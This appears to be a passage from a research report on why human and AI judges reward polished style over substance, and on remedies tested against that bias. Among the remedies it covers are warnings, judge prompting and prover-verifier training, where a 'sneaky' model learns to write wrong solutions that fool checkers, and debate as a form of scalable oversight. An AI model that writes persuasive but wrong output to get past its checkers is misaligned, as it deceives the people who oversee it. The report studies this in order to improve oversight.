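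The human judges in Soumik's formatting experiment made 60 choices, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. For the 137,293 French votes, it is about 0.3 points. Public rankings can therefore reveal effects that a small experiment would miss. They also show how people vote on their own questions when no researcher has prepared the answers.

More votes don't help establish which answer was better. If good answers also tend to be well formatted, ten times as many votes will measure the same mixture of quality and style more precisely. Conferences and prizes usually lack a known right answer too. The NeurIPS citations are a partial exception because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, but checking this doesn't show whether the paper citing it deserved to be accepted.

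## Tests of ways to make judges look past style

Adding more votes can't correct for a preference that most voters share. Researchers have also tried changing how people read, how an AI judge reaches its verdict, how a model writes its answer, and what counts as proof. A good remedy makes judges better at telling good text from text that only sounds good, but some remedies only make them stricter with everything.

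### Asking readers to explain

In *Understanding and assessing Bullshit Vulnerability*, Secară (2018) asked 132 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, ten random statements, five of Chopra's tweets and ten motivational quotations. One group only rated them. A second group first wrote what each statement meant and why it was profound. Secară told a third group to think about the same questions because they would have to write down their answers later, but they never did.

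| Group | Participants | Random statements and tweets | Quotations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated only | 50 | 2.84 | 3.61 | 0.78 |
| Expected to explain later | 50 | 3.09 | 3.72 | 0.63 |
| Explained before rating | 32 | 2.36 | 3.36 | 1.00 |

Explaining lowered the ratings of the pseudo-profound statements, while expecting to explain raised them. Neither group differed reliably from the first in a simple comparison, but both did once Secară accounted for scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The changes in the last column could be due to chance. Writing took almost twice as long and fewer people finished, so those who did may have been unusually careful. The instruction to think about why a statement was profound may have led the third group to look for depth. A developer who tells raters that they might have to justify their scores should probably avoid wording that assumes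 the answer is good.

In the studies that Kara-Yakoubian describes, explaining their ratings didn't help participants judge scientific nonsense. Half of the participants saw the statements attributed to authorities. Even after explaining their ratings, they found some of the nonsense attributed to famous scientists nearly as convincing as true statements from anonymous sources. Asking for explanations may therefore fail to help raters when they work outside their own field.

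Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of exposing the gap in circular explanations. Jargon made a circular explanation about 1.1 points more satisfying before people wrote their own explanation, but only about 0.5 points more satisfying afterwards. A follow-up question that only a complete explanation could answer had a similar effect, cutting jargon's advantage from about 1.0 points to 0.5.

The follow-up question doesn't seem to have helped people tell circular explanations from complete ones, though. By the paper's estimates, satisfaction with explanations containing jargon fell by about 0.2 points whether they were circular or complete. The advantage of jargon also shrank because people became slightly more satisfied with the plain circular explanations. Someone who knows the subject also has to write the question.

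### Warnings and hard-to-read type

Most research on warnings concerns repetition. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combines 182 studies and estimates that repetition raises belief by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for publication bias. Telling people before the first reading that some statements could be false made no reliable difference (0.34 with a warning, 0.44 without). Having people judge each statement's truth on first reading reduced the effect to 0.10, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) report in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that the effect disappears when people focus on accuracy.

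More specific warnings may work better. In *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) told participants that half of the statements were false, which lowered the credibility of repeated statements but not of new ones. Of these experiments, *Unveiling the truth* (Nadarevic and Aßfalg, 2016) came closest to warning participants about fluency itself. It explained the repetition effect to them and asked them to prevent it, which also reduced the effect.

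Repetition probably sways a rater who checks each claim on first reading less than one who only picks a favorite answer. But these experiments used factual claims, not empty sentences.

Telling people to expect nonsense seems to help them recognize empty sentences. Secară describes a 2016 study in which Pennycook told participants that some statements were made of randomly selected words and asked them to separate the meaningful statements from the senseless ones, which they could do reliably. Raters of AI answers could get the same warning, though it might also make them reject difficult passages that make sense.

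Tracy, Porot and colleagues (2023), in *Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit*, varied how easy empty text was to read by printing random sentences or paragraphs in either a plain font or an ornate script. People rated how profound, meaningful, understandable and believable each one was. In three studies, the ornate script lowered the combined rating by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. In one of these studies, the researchers also timed the participants, who spent longer on the ornate script, so they weren't just skipping it.

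The fourth study added inspirational quotations. This time the script had no reliable overall effect and didn't help people tell the quotations from the random sentences. So printing AI answers in an awkward font would slow raters down for little or no benefit.

### Paraphrase and negation tests

Readers can also test a sentence by restating or reversing it. They could try this on "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", one of Pennycook's random statements, and on "Every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence", a theorem that mathematics students learn early.

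In the paraphrase test, several readers separately restate a sentence in plain words, and someone compares their versions. Secară's participants gave the random statement incompatible meanings. One thought it meant that "incompleteness breeds anxiety", another that the goal is to return to what we were in the beginning, and a third compared wholeness to founding a family. Mathematicians would agree on what the theorem means. If an endless list of numbers stays between two limits, you can pick an endless selection from it, in order, that closes in on a single value.

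Cohen's negation test also separates the two. "Wholeness does not quiet infinite phenomena" sounds about as plausible as the original, whereas "Some bounded sequence of real numbers has no convergent subsequence" is provably false.

The results of both tests depend on the reader. Someone who doesn't know mathematical analysis would wrongly flag the theorem as empty. A reader who has found a personal meaning in the random sentence, as Dalton's Buddhist friend might have, could easily paraphrase it and reject its negation. Comparing several readers' paraphrases helps with this second problem, unless the readers all share a tradition.

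Metaphors cause a different difficulty, because readers can interpret them differently even when they aren't empty. Pennycook and colleagues treat "A wet person does not fear the rain" as conventionally profound. One reader might take it to mean that people with nothing left to lose can't be threatened, and another that experience cures fear. Asking for the literal meaning first would show that both readers understand it the same way, whereas Secară's participants had no shared literal meaning to start from.

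False statements can pass both tests. "Blue light causes bixonimania" is easy to paraphrase and clearly differs from its negation, but the disease doesn't exist.

An AI judge could run the tests too, but a language model can write a fluent paraphrase of almost anything. Several paraphrases from one model might agree because of the model's tendencies rather than the sentence's meaning. Before using the tests, a developer should measure how often they misclassify empty and difficult passages from the relevant field.

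### Changing how an AI judge reaches its verdict

Soumik compared ways of prompting five AI judges. The test used 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, labeled with the answer people preferred, and 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficially attractive features. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts matched the labels. In the combined method, the judge scores the answers against a rubric and reasons step by step. It does this twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts disagree.

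| Judge | MT-Bench: minimal prompt | MT-Bench: step by step | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: minimal prompt | LLMBar: step by step | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
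| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

A rubric alone changed agreement on MT-Bench by only −1 to +2 points, and it lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 8 points. The combined method gave the best result on MT-Bench. It cost about 0.1 cents per comparison with Gemini Flash and 1.5 cents with Claude. But it made three of the five judges worse on LLMBar, probably because a tie is always wrong when one answer is clearly better. Step-by-step reasoning is safer because it never lowered agreement on either set.

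Higher agreement with people didn't always mean less bias towards formatting. On Soumik's scale, where 0 means no preference, Claude's preference for formatted answers fell from 0.68 to 0.49 with step-by-step reasoning. But it rose to 0.73 with the combined method, which had improved Claude's agreement with people the most. Reversing the order of the answers can't remove a preference for formatting, because the formatted answer is formatted in either position.

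Reference answers help a judge that would otherwise have to solve the problem itself. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 judgments on mathematics questions with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer. But nobody can supply a correct answer to an open research question. Even with a reference answer, the AI judge of the Polish legal exam often disagreed with the committee.

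A panel of different models can't vote away a bias that its members share, and a majority vote can even strengthen it. If three judges each independently prefer the formatted version in 80% of pairs, the share in which the majority prefers it is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%. Soumik cites a 2024 study by Verga and others in which diverse panels were more reliable, and a 2025 study by Ma and others in which additional perspectives amplified some biases. A panel also needs at least one call per member.

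Another remedy is to put all answers into the same plain style before judging them. Soumik recommends this for formatting but didn't test it. A simple program can strip out headings and bold type without changing the words. An LLM that rewrites the prose could change the content too, for example by repairing a weak argument. If it were asked to put "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" plainly, it would have to invent a meaning, and the judge would then score that meaning instead of the original answer. A developer could check for this by rewriting answers with known faults and seeing whether the faults remain.

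Developers can also train a judge on pairs of answers that match in style and differ in quality. Suppose a reward model scores each answer as its quality Q plus b times its polish P. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, only the difference between the scores matters:

r(A) − r(B) = [Q(A) − Q(B)] + b[P(A) − P(B)]

When the two answers are equally polished, the last term is zero whatever the value of b. Training on matched pairs therefore neither creates a preference for polish nor removes an existing one. To remove it, the developer needs pairs in which the plainer answer is better, or pairs with the same content in two styles and a tie as the correct verdict. Soumik cites 2024 work by Park and others in which debiased training data reduced bias in specially trained judges. The main difficulty is producing enough pairs whose quality is known.

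### Making the answer easier to check

Prover-verifier training rewards a model for solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They rewarded a large model, the prover, for correct solutions that a small verifier model rated highly when it was in the "helpful" role, and for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly when it was in the "sneaky" role. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

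As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful solutions but worse at checking the sneaky ones, so the method also produced a model that was better at misleading people. The helpful model also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss called the "legibility tax".

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid that tax by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem and stays fixed during training, while the other learns to translate the solution into a form that the verifier can check. The paper reports more legible solutions with no loss of accuracy, but it leaves testing with human readers to future work. It also suggests that the original tax may have arisen partly because the prover didn't reason before writing its solution.

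In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using a story that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. The debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from the story, so the judges received evidence as well as arguments.

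Other results are less favorable to debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues stated their finding in the title of a 2022 paper, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on tasks without this difference in information.

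Debate could in principle help a judge recognize empty prose, because an opponent can ask what a sentence means. But the opponent's rhetoric might also sway the judge. A direct test would have one debater defend an empty passage and the other a meaningful one, then compare the judge's choices with those it makes without a debate.

### Replacing the judge with a proof checker

When a computer checks every step of a proof, neither the writing style nor the author's reputation can affect the result. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules.

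People still have to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a theorem about subtraction may not mean what a reader expects. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows, so Lean will accept a proof of a worthless theorem. The English summary can also overstate what the theorem proves. Checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but it requires an expert.

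A correct proof also doesn't show that its author understands it. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee therefore requires a video in which an author explains the work (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). Authors may use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

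An actor like Dr. Fox could memorize a good script, and a lively delivery might improve reviewers' opinion of the paper. Fox even got through half an hour of discussion, though his listeners weren't experts in game theory. STOC's reviewers know the field and can compare the video with the paper, so double talk would be much riskier. Someone who memorized a correct explanation written by an AI would be harder to catch.

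Live questions about a particular step, like Cruz and Lombrozo's follow-up question, would be a stronger test but would take more of the reviewers' time. Making the author's name public should also discourage bluffing, since other specialists can question the author later.

### Which remedies researchers have tried on empty text

Psychologists have tested three methods on pseudo-profound statements: explanation, advance warning that some statements are nonsense, and hard-to-read type. They have also tested follow-up questions on circular explanations. Only the tests of advance warning gave clear evidence that people could tell nonsense from meaningful statements, and the participants in those tests sorted sentences rather than rating their depth. Dolan reports that the 2025 meta-analysis team still lists training in critical thinking as something for future studies to test.

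The closest test for AI judges is Herrera-Berg's use of worked examples, which made GPT-4 stricter only with empty statements. Tests of Soumik's prompts, reference answers, prover-verifier training and debate all used answers that were wrong or less preferred, not empty. The experiments on warnings about repetition used factual claims rather than empty ones.

A judge could therefore improve on all of these tasks and still give an empty paragraph a high score. Researchers could test this by having AI judges score empty and meaningful passages matched for vocabulary, length and formatting, with and without each remedy, and calculating d′ each time.
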